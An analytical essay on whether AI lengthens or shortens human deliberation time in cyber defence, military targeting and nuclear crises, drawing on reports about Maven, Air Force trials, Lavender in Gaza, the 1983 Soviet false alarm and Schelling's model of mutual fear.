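Suppose defenders keep 100 flaws secret for three months while they prepare patches. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding each flaw in a given month, they find about 6 of them in that time. If AI raises that chance to 20%, they find about 49. A one-month embargo would reduce this to about 20, but it only helps if software makers can finish their patches within a month. These rates are invented, but they show why the best length for an embargo depends on how good attackers' tools are.

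Early access to a strong AI model gives defenders a similar head start. Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) without human guidance. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners used a preview of the model to search important software. watchTowr's article reports that, by Anthropic's count, they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in one month. The partners could start repairs before attackers had a comparable tool.

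That advantage lasts only until attackers get a model that is about as good. The head start protects organisations outside the partnership only once they install the resulting patches. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned that these organisations might face several emergencies a month on the scale of Log4j, a 2021 flaw in a widely used software component. The alliance recommended hiring extra staff before automation was ready and treating burnout as a security risk. So the partners' head start may force everyone else to rush, especially if many patches arrive together.

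A defender with a long head start may still miss weaknesses that an attacker can find. Lohn imagines a defender's AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while an attacker's weaker AI finds a thousand. The attacker still succeeds if any of the thousand is missing from the million. If both search at random and the defender has fixed 99% of all weaknesses, about ten of the attacker's thousand will still work. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one can find, none will. How much time the defender gains from a head start therefore depends on whether the two sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

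### Fast tactics, slow choices

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, separates the technical steps of an attack or defence from the choices about what to do and why. Some technical steps, such as scanning a network, are already so fast that AI can't speed them up much, and large AI models are slow compared with ordinary software. AI helps more with steps that used to take skilled people a long time, such as finding flaws and writing patches.

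The larger choices stay slow because people have to weigh competing aims. When a hospital must decide whether to shut down its records system to stop a possible theft, its doctors, lawyers and managers may disagree, and some may not know what they prefer until someone asks them. Lohn expects some delay to remain even if machines become better than people at making such decisions, because the machines would still have to find out what people want.

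The pace then depends largely on how much people are willing to delegate to machines. Lohn argues that fear of AI may lead them to delegate more than evidence that the machines are ready would. An organisation that believes its adversary has stopped waiting for human decisions may stop waiting too.

Events since Lohn published the argument in April 2025 support the part about speed. Within about a year, AI systems were finding thousands of flaws, while patching still depended on approvals and restarts. Lohn had expected many attackers to have fewer approvals to wait for than defenders, and attackers have begun to delegate whole operations to AI. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to run full attacks against roughly 30 targets.

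The evidence on fear is mixed. The Cloud Security Alliance told security teams to treat AI agents as a requirement, saying that teams without them cannot match AI-assisted attackers. India's cybersecurity agency issued guidance that pointed towards patching some critical flaws in less than a day, although watchTowr doubts that most companies could do so. Both responses fit Lohn's argument, but AI had also become much more capable by then, so it is hard to tell whether fear or better AI prompted them. Mogull said that many security workers were sceptical because they had tried weaker models, and that showing them what newer ones could do worked better than arguing. For those workers, at least, capability seems to have mattered more than fear.

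A defender who overestimates attackers may also give up more time to deliberate than necessary. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and Verizon used some of the results. According to CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, attackers mostly used AI to speed up known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations in Verizon's study involved rare techniques. Defenders can prepare for known techniques before an attack, even if they will have little time once it begins.

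### Containing an attack automatically

Defenders can prepare by automating containment. Security software that detects a likely intruder can disconnect a computer from the network, stop a program or lock an account without waiting for approval. People delegate this fast decision by setting beforehand what the software may do and how strong the evidence must be. If the software acts in time, the attack stops spreading, and they have more time to investigate and make slower decisions.

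The main drawback is false alarms, which can outnumber real attacks even when the software is accurate. Suppose a company's software examines 100,000 events a day, 10 of which are real attacks. It catches 9 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events, or about 100. If it disconnects a computer each time, only 8% of the disconnections stop an attack. If a person needs 30 minutes to check and reconnect each computer, the company loses 50 hours of computer use a day to false alarms.

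Automatic containment is still worthwhile if:

**chance the alarm is real × harm prevented by acting at once > chance it is false × harm from a needless interruption**

With these numbers, acting at once is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 11 times as much harm as a needless interruption causes. That is likely for an office laptop, since an intruder could use it to reach the rest of the network, and its owner can usually wait half an hour. It may not be for a server that runs hospital equipment. If better AI cut false alarms from 100 a day to 10, the required ratio would fall to just over one, and the company could safely delegate many more of these decisions.

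Defenders can make other temporary changes while they test a patch. WatchTowr, which sells automatic protection of this kind, suggests restricting access to a vulnerable program or switching off the affected feature. Existing controls can also help. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that filtering outgoing network traffic blocked every public exploit for Log4j. These measures give defenders more time to decide without requiring them to patch faster, though they may not stop an attacker who finds another way to use the flaw.

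Lohn notes that defenders often need approval from users or managers before they stop a program or wipe a computer. They can get that approval before an attack. A hospital's doctors and security staff could agree that software may disconnect any office laptop immediately but must call a named person before doing anything to the patient-record server. They would also have to agree on what happens if nobody answers.

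## Does AI give military planners more time to choose?

A military staff usually starts planning an air strike three days ahead. Much of that time goes on paperwork and coordination, which AI can speed up. *Beyond Targeting*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the standard US process and where software could help.

| Stage | Hours before the day of the strikes | What the staff do | What AI could do |
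|---|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into priorities | Outside CSET's proposal |
| Choose targets | 60 to 36 | Propose and rank targets | Combine reports in one up-to-date record |
| Assign weapons and aircraft | 48 to 18 | Match each target with a weapon, aircraft, crew and refuelling | Show what is available and draft the schedule |
| Write orders | 18 to 12 | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and routes | Generate the documents for people to check |

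Staff often choose targets using spreadsheets and slides, so when one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list, another may keep working from a copy that still shows it as a target. Scheduling the aircraft takes another 12 to 18 hours. CSET compares this to the routing problem that parcel companies solve every day, and expects software to draft a schedule in minutes, which people could then check and revise in a few hours.

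No single system does all of this for air strikes yet. For artillery and missiles, the US Army has the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version that US forces in the Middle East used in 2024 drew on 179 sources of data. AI marks possible targets in drone and satellite images. A user can select one, compare the weapons that could reach it and order the strike, all in the same program. The Decoder, summarising newspaper reports, writes that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, and that the system proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them and recommended weapons.

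Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Maven project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the time spent gathering data, they would have about five hours to analyse it.

Faster staff work can also let a commander decide later. Staff now close the target list 36 hours before the day of the strikes, because they need that time to schedule aircraft and write orders. If they needed only 6 hours, they could keep the list open for 30 more hours and remove a target when new information arrived.

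But an army can also use the time saved to cut staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If the people in the older cell also spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did the work of at least 60 full-time analysts, which is more than 20 people can do even if software gathers all their data. Cukor's 3% figure was rough, and AI now does some of the analysis, but the smaller staff probably gives each target less human thought.

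### Trials of AI planning tools

The US Air Force tests planning tools in two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second trial, in summer 2025, seven teams of developers watched military crews at work and built software to match weapons with targets. In the third, that September, the task was to produce complete courses of action, such as a plan for rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged.

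The results below come from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and, for the third trial, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons with targets | Draft courses of action |
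| Time people took | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time AI took | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality | AI about as accurate as people | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's |

A general involved in the second trial said that the software offered ten options while people offered three, but that some of the ten would not work. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover.

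The third trial was hard on the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put participants under stress. Most participants had trained mainly for air operations and often forgot or misremembered parts of a briefing of about 20 pages. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data for its software to read. Drafting courses of action was also only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force could carry out. The trial is good evidence that AI drafts plans quickly, and newer models would probably do even better. It is weaker evidence that AI in 2025 could outplan an experienced staff on a familiar problem.

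In the third trial, AI saved about 18 minutes per problem. An officer who spent all of that time comparing ten AI drafts would have less than two minutes for each. If 97% of drafts are viable and errors occur independently, about a quarter of sets of ten would contain at least one that isn't viable. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Looking at each of one tool's solutions for ten seconds would take almost 17 hours.

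The Air Force measured the speed, number and quality of the options, and researchers collected data on the participants' workload. But the published accounts do not show how long people spent comparing options, or whether they used the time saved to reconsider. A Canadian captain hoped AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". The US colonel in charge was pleased that the output of the second trial would let commanders carry out several attacks at once.

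Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's account of a 2026 trial, quotes a researcher who found that good tools could free up people's "cognitive resources", but it does not report what people did with those resources. A colonel said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs. Those trials would better test whether AI helps people deliberate, especially if researchers recorded how participants spent their time.

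*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how allied forces used software to combine sensor data during live-fire and amphibious operations at the 2025 Talisman Sabre exercise. Kreps warns that exercises without the stress and surprises of a real opponent may overstate how well such tools would work in battle.

### More time or more strikes?

Commanders who want to get through Boyd's loop faster than the enemy have a reason to use the time AI saves to speed up their operations. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), sent senior leaders an AI strategy declaring that "speed wins". He ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main AI projects put their tools into use and how long their operational cycles took, but did not ask how long people spent on review. Much of the memo is about buying and updating software quickly, which need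 not rush decisions in battle. But one project covers AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

US forces used some of these tools in the war with Iran, which began in late February 2026. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He added that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His spokesman told Bloomberg, in a report that Jewish World Review republished, that AI did the initial screening so that analysts could focus on higher-level analysis and verification. If so, the analysts may have gained time to think about each target, but neither man said how long they spent.

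US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks they were hitting 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. But Cooper called the assault nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By either comparison, some of the time AI saved probably went into striking more targets.

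A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to consider each target, because many of them work in parallel and a staff can examine targets for months before a war starts.

On the first day, a US Tomahawk missile hit a school in the city of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The military's preliminary findings indicate that the strike relied on data about nine years old, from when the building was part of a military compound. In *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Burak Oktenli argues that faster targeting removed the interval in which somebody would have checked the data. Defense One (2026) also published an argument that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps.

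This is plausible, but those findings do not show that AI or haste caused the mistake. Outdated or mistaken information led to strikes on the wrong targets long before Maven, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A staff working slowly from several versions of a spreadsheet could make the same error. Faster preparation could have given people more time to check the building, but only if someone had made that check part of the process.

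### The chocolate factory

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay in the US Army War College's online journal, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras argue that people will struggle to stay in control even if commanders want them in control. The title refers to an old television comedy in which two women must wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat or hide the ones they can't wrap. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

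Hill and Gerras argue that more sensors, more autonomous weapons and more connections between them will require faster and more complicated decisions, while people lose control over the pace. When one person is slow to approve an action, other machines may miss the moment when they were supposed to act together. Each later recommendation then rests on older information, so the delays compound.

People then become a bottleneck. Suppose a drone force sends an officer three requests a minute, and each needs 30 seconds of thought. The officer can answer only two a minute, so the queue grows by one request every minute. After ten minutes, a new request waits five minutes, and after an hour it waits half an hour, by which time many of the targets may have moved.

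Overwhelmed people are then likely to improvise. They might approve a bundle of recommendations without looking at each one, or accept the AI's advice without doing the proper checks. They might also change the system's settings without permission, so that it shows them less information or handles more decisions itself. They still appear to be in control, but they have delegated many of the decisions that the AI was helping them make.

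Hill and Gerras reluctantly conclude that militaries will probably give machines the power to make lethal decisions. They doubt that requiring human approval for everything can work in high-intensity war. As in the Amdahl example, a 30-second human review takes up a larger share of the total time as the machines get faster.

The essay offers no experiment, and its conclusion depends on people being unable to slow the flow of requests. In the example, a second officer would prevent the queue. If requests came ten times as fast, the force would need 15 officers, which might still be practical. A commander could also launch fewer drones, or decide in advance which kinds of target they may attack in which area. It is harder to judge what the commander would give up by doing so. If a 30-second delay gives the enemy a large advantage, the commander will face strong pressure to remove the officer,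 but otherwise the force can give the officer time to think.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of hurried approvals comes from Gaza. In 2023 and 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported on several AI systems that Israel used to propose targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One of them, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants. An anonymous intelligence officer told the magazines that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) write in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that the check was often only to make sure that the target was male.

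The magazines' sources also said that AI had increased target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. One officer described a backlog of 36,000 people. If that rate is right, about 3,600 of them would be on the list by mistake.

In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to independently verify that each target met the requirements of international law.

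The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate. Several sources described similar pressure, which makes the account more credible, but no published log confirms the figure or shows how many other officers worked the same way. It is also unclear what other people checked before or after the approval.

If the officer's estimate is accurate, a lack of time alone does not explain the haste. Sixty approvals at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. At ten minutes each, they would take ten hours, which two officers could split. Even the backlog of 36,000 would take 6,000 hours at that pace, or about a month for 25 officers working eight hours a day. To allow this, the military would have had to accept slower approvals or assign more people, and the reported pressure to produce targets was a reason not to do either.

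### When the enemy sets the clock

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time that is inherently short and time that people make short. In missile defence, time is inherently short. Systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets have milliseconds to react, so a person can only decide in advance when to switch them on. According to ARI, the Aegis system on warships can go from detecting a threat to firing in seconds, with supervisors who can override it. Such automation is much older than today's AI. In the 1980s, the US military deployed air defences that could engage incoming missiles automatically once operators allowed it.

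Targets that will soon move fall between these cases and a fully planned strike. Suppose an enemy missile launcher will drive away 20 minutes after it appears. If a staff needs 15 minutes to identify it and 3 to carry out an attack, the commander has 2 minutes to decide. If AI cuts identification to 2 minutes, the commander has 15 minutes. But if the enemy also uses AI and can move the launcher after 8 minutes, the commander has only 3. In this example, the first side to adopt AI gains time to deliberate, but loses most of that gain when the other side adopts it too.

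A commander can often postpone a strike on a building because the target can't move, though bad weather, other operations or a political deadline may make the timing matter. Oktenli's preferred model is the US attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, in which seven bombers dropped 14 bombs in about 25 minutes. The crews acted quickly because other people had already made the hardest decisions, and planners had spent years choosing and testing the weapon for those targets.

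Oktenli accepts that a few closely watched sites are easier to plan for than thousands of targets, and that no army can script most of its battles in advance. He therefore asks only that every process keep a point where someone confirms that the data are current and takes responsibility for using force. Such a point also matters to NATO allies, which have traditionally been able to use a "red card" to refuse a strike that breaks their own rules. An officer can't use one without time to see the target, the evidence and the legal basis.

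### Can AI slow a decision down?

Military staff can also use AI to find reasons to wait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches documents and other unstructured data for signs that civilians may be at risk. People rarely have time to search that much material by hand. A commander who learns that a supposed barracks now has a playground would have good reason to stop and investigate.

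Kreps proposes common rules for acting on a system's confidence scores. The force could act immediately on a high score, while a medium score would require human review and a low one would require more intelligence. Suppose a staff has 125 hours to review 1,000 possible targets. It could spend seven and a half minutes on each. If it reviewed only the 250 with medium scores, it could spend half an hour on each.

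Errors are dangerous in the cases that skip review. CSET warns that image-recognition systems can report high confidence in a wrong answer. A system might also correctly identify a building's location and shape but rely on a nine-year-old record of who uses it. Kreps's rule would work better if a high score required recent evidence about the people inside as well as a clear image of the building.

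The record gives little reason to assume that better detection protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased and saw no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The number of strikes that relied on Maven is still secret, so the comparison can't show that the AI caused the increase.

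Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack. A survivor later said that he and his two friends, who were killed, were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. AI gave the commander another decision to make during the raid. Alerts about new targets can add to the pressure, but AI can also give people a reason to delay by alerting them to missing evidence.

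### What US rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also includes safeguards on testing, how systems present information, and operators' control. But it does not define the appropriate level of judgment or set a minimum time for review. ARI argues that an operator could comply by approving a recommendation after only a glance, and that some systems could comply without a human approving each attack. Since the directive covers weapons, it may not apply to software that only proposes targets for people to approve.

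Official statements sometimes sound stricter. Cooper said that people would always make the final decisions, and Defense One describes US policy as requiring people to select all targets. But a person can select a target in 20 seconds, which both that requirement and ARI's proposed five-second minimum would allow.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take precautions, including verifying targets as far as is feasible. Amoroso and colleagues argue that approvals like those the magazines reported would break this rule. But the law doesn't set a minimum review time, and a single minimum would be hard to choose, because ten minutes might be far too long for deciding whether to intercept a missile and far too short for deciding whether to strike an apartment block. A rule could instead delay a planned strike until someone has completed specific checks, such as confirming within the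 past day that a building is still in military use.

An internal rule of this kind could be fragile because Hegseth's memo created a board that can waive requirements not set by law if they hold up the adoption of AI. The board could not waive ARI's minimum if Congress wrote it into law, as ARI wants. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

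## Can AI lengthen the minutes leaders have in a nuclear crisis?

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Missiles from submarines near the US coast could arrive in about half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. Flight time sets the outer limit on how long leaders have to decide, and better Russian software would not shorten it, so leaders should be able to keep any minutes that AI saves on their own side. In trading or cyber defence, by contrast, a rival with faster tools can bring the deadline forward.

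A rival can still shorten the warning time by building different weapons. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, warns that US sensors may detect advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons too late.

### From detection to launch

US satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars in places such as Greenland and Alaska detect the missiles. Officers treat a warning as a real threat only if two kinds of sensor that work differently confirm it. Analysts also consider whether an attack makes sense in the current political situation. If the threat still looks serious, the president joins a conference with the defence secretary and military leaders, who describe the attack and the possible responses. Only the president can order a launch, and nobody can call the missiles back afterwards.

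Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than 10 minutes. Brown's brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a maximum of 12 minutes, while Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because they allow different amounts of time for the other steps.

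The example below shows how much AI might help. The seven minutes for the last step before the total come from a 1975 report by the research organisation RAND, which the National Security Archive (2019) describes. The other steps are invented to fit a 30-minute flight.

| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect and confirm the launch | 9 | 8 |
| Officers assess the warning and call a conference | 6 | 3 |
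| Advisers brief the president | 3 | 2 |
| The order goes out and US missiles reach a high altitude | 7 | 7 |
| **Left for the president to decide** | **5** | **10** |

AI saves only five minutes here, but that doubles the president's deliberation time. It can't shorten the first step much, because radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine and took 15 minutes to arrive, there would not be enough time for all the steps even with AI, unless the sensors could confirm the launch much sooner.

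### When thirty minutes is not the deadline

This timeline matters most for launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States can't move the hundreds of missiles it keeps in underground silos, so a president who waits may lose them. But bombers can take off, and submarines at sea are very hard to find. A president could therefore wait out the attack and still retaliate hours or days later.

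Chambers and colleagues report that successive administrations have chosen not to rely on launch on warning. They consider a massive surprise attack the least likely reason for a quick nuclear decision. A more likely reason is an enemy's use of a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. The president would then feel pressure to respond within hours or days, before the enemy struck again or allies lost confidence, but would have no fixed deadline.

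### What General Cotton wants to speed up

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reports that he also insisted that a human make the decision. The next month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he said he wanted AI to save time by sorting surveillance data that staff would otherwise never look at and by showing him the status of his own forces. He hoped to offer the president options in minutes instead of hours.

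Cotton's largest savings would come in slower crises, because AI can't save hours in a process that lasts 30 minutes. Suppose a president wants to respond within 12 hours, and the staff needs five hours to understand the situation and four to prepare options. That leaves three hours to deliberate. If AI cuts the time for preparing options to ten minutes, the president has almost seven hours. The president could also reject the first set of options and ask for another, which would have been impossible when each set took four hours.

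Under launch on warning, the president would mostly choose from plans the military had prepared long before. AI might make it possible to change one of those plans in time. It could also help with the warning. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to combine data from several sensors, which could reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner.

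In mid-2025, they thought it highly likely that the United States was already bringing advanced AI into its nuclear command systems. A few months later, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into such systems. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, was more worried about AI in ordinary intelligence work. Its mistakes could reach a president through several reports. The president might not know that AI had shaped any of those reports, and in a crisis there might be no time to find out.

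### The false alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union once tried to gain time with better warning technology, which then produced a false alarm. Its radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond to an attack. It tried to extend this to about 30 minutes by adding satellites that watched American missile fields, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellites falsely reported a launch from the United States, then four more. They had joined the command system only that year.

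Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that checked such warnings. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Forden and colleagues think high clouds had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The satellite's viewing angle normally prevented this, but near the equinox the sun could line up with the missile fields.

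Petrov had no better sensor data than the computer, but he used the minutes he had to ask whether the data made sense. Chatham House notes that he also knew the warning system was unreliable. An AI model today might produce the same argument about five missiles. But if warning systems become much more reliable, the next officer may have less reason to doubt them, which would increase automation bias.

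Many accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they say he prevented a nuclear war. Several higher headquarters would still have examined the warning, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory before launching. According to Chatham House, confirming the attack could have led to a preliminary command, which would have prepared the system to pass on a launch order. That would still have been dangerous, especially if the United States had noticed the preparations.

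The United States had false alarms too. In 1979 somebody loaded a simulated Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another. Chambers and colleagues say that staff recognised every false missile warning before the president had to make a decision. They think a mistaken response is more likely during a real war, because leaders could misread an actual attack or misjudge how the enemy would react.

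### Fear of the other side's fear

A leader may also rush because the other side might. Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In a later book version, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

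Schelling found that if both men are rational and know the basic risks, these fears need not keep growing as each thinks about what the other is thinking. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and suffering one −0.5. If both attack at once, each gets 0. There is also a known chance, P, that a side will attack even though it shouldn't, perhaps by accident.

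Take a side that never makes such a mistake itself but faces a rival that might. If P is 20%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.7, while attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. It should wait. If P is 80%, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so it should attack. In general, waiting is better as long as:

**P < 1 − h**

where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. Here the limit is 50%. If both sides are below it and know this, neither has a reason to attack out of fear. If one side is above it, the other attacks, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too.

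Schelling did find that fear can spiral when people are nervous or depend on imperfect warning systems. A system may mistake seagulls for attacking planes, or the reverse. A side that becomes more afraid of missing an attack will respond to weaker evidence, which makes an accidental attack more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and may do the same.

A simplified version shows how much this could matter. Suppose each side starts with a 1% chance of attacking by mistake. For every percentage point of risk from its rival, it adds k points of its own. The two sides settle at:

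**chance of a mistaken attack = 1% ÷ (1 − k)**

If k is 0.5, the chance on each side doubles to 2%. If k is 0.9, it rises to 10%, and if k is 1 or more, the risk keeps growing. Better AI could lower the starting risk, since Schelling thought money and ingenuity could reduce both kinds of warning error. But if AI halved the starting risk to 0.5% and made leaders jumpier, raising k from 0.5 to 0.9, each side would end up at 5%, worse than the original 2%.

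### How leaders could lose the time again

AI could make leaders more nervous by speeding up conventional war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that a government might fear losing so quickly that it would have no time for a considered nuclear decision. It could respond by adopting launch on warning, or by authorising officers in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with their leaders.

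This danger is greater when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Saltini and colleagues note that most US nuclear command systems also support conventional operations. An enemy might attack a communications satellite to slow conventional air strikes, and the US president might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. A quicker conventional campaign could damage more of these systems before anyone had time to explain what the attacks were for.

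AI could also help an enemy find the forces that allow leaders to wait. Drones and software might track mobile missile launchers, and underwater sensors might detect submarines. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all of a country's launchers is 35% if there are 10, but only 0.5% if there are 50. If better tracking raises the success rate for each launcher to 99%, the chance of destroying all of them rises to 90% for 10 launchers and 61% for 50.

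Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work so well soon. A launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a missile arrives. Searching the ocean would take huge numbers of sensors, and underwater vehicles have limited power and can't easily send data. But a government that isn't sure whether its submarines are still hidden may act as though they aren't. A rival's software can therefore make leaders feel that they must decide before a missile lands, even though it can't shorten the missile's flight.

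### Would a confident state automate less?

Horowitz argues that the danger depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state confident that it could retaliate has little reason to trust an unreliable AI with warning or launch decisions just to save a few minutes, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in a first strike may take the risk.

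The Soviet Union provides some support. According to Brown, Soviet leaders worried more than American leaders about an attack that would kill them before they could respond. In 1985, the Soviet Union deployed a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. Experts disagree about how it worked, but in most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the launch order.

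But Perimeter may also have given Soviet leaders more time. If they believed it would ensure retaliation after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Automation that works only after an attack therefore threatens deliberation less than automation that responds to a warning, though a malfunction in either could be catastrophic.

Russia is a harder case for the argument. Chambers and colleagues describe its nuclear forces as quite survivable, yet it has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater weapon that would carry a nuclear warhead. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that Russia doubts its ability to retaliate.

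Horowitz also expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting because they may feel vulnerable, but he does not show that either has automated its warning or launch decisions. Dictators may prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey, but they also want to keep control of the weapons themselves. Horowitz's argument is a reasonable guide to where the pressure to automate will be greatest, but the evidence for it is thin because there are so few nuclear states and they keep so much secret.

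### What experienced players did

In early 2023 the US research centre CSIS tested whether a rival's use of AI would make people escalate a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They advised a fictional nuclear state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a rival nuclear state. One randomly chosen group knew how much AI the rival used, and the other did not.

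In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of measure, and nobody relied on military force alone. In discussion, players looked for ways to talk directly to the rival's leaders. Players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities emphasized diplomacy more.

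This is some evidence that experienced people don't escalate just because a rival uses AI. But with only 29 players, the exercises could have missed a substantial effect. The rival's moves also followed a script. The experiment varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but it didn't give them AI tools of their own or shorten their time to decide, so it can't show whether such tools would help leaders deliberate during a real attack.

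### Measures that protect time

Leaders gain the most time when their forces can survive an attack, because leaders then don't have to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive. Chambers and colleagues recommend protecting the weapons and the communications that leaders need to command them. They also want senior advisers to practise, since most have had little exposure to nuclear decisions and could waste minutes learning the procedure. They based these recommendations on 33 interviews, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, and acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective.

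The president could also give up launch on warning, which critics of the option say would force leaders to wait for better information. Chambers and colleagues oppose this because an attacker who can't be sure of destroying US missiles on the ground has less reason to try. But they say Russia almost certainly couldn't destroy most US nuclear forces unless it became much better at finding submarines. As long as that is true, launch on warning probably adds only a little to deterrence, while a mistaken launch would be irreversible.

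Some proposals would make a quick launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. The main objection is that both sides might hurry to put the warheads back in a crisis, and each might attack before the other finished. Brown would prefer that the president tell the military to plan for retaliation over several days and keep some forces ready, mainly to allow time to confirm who had attacked and how.

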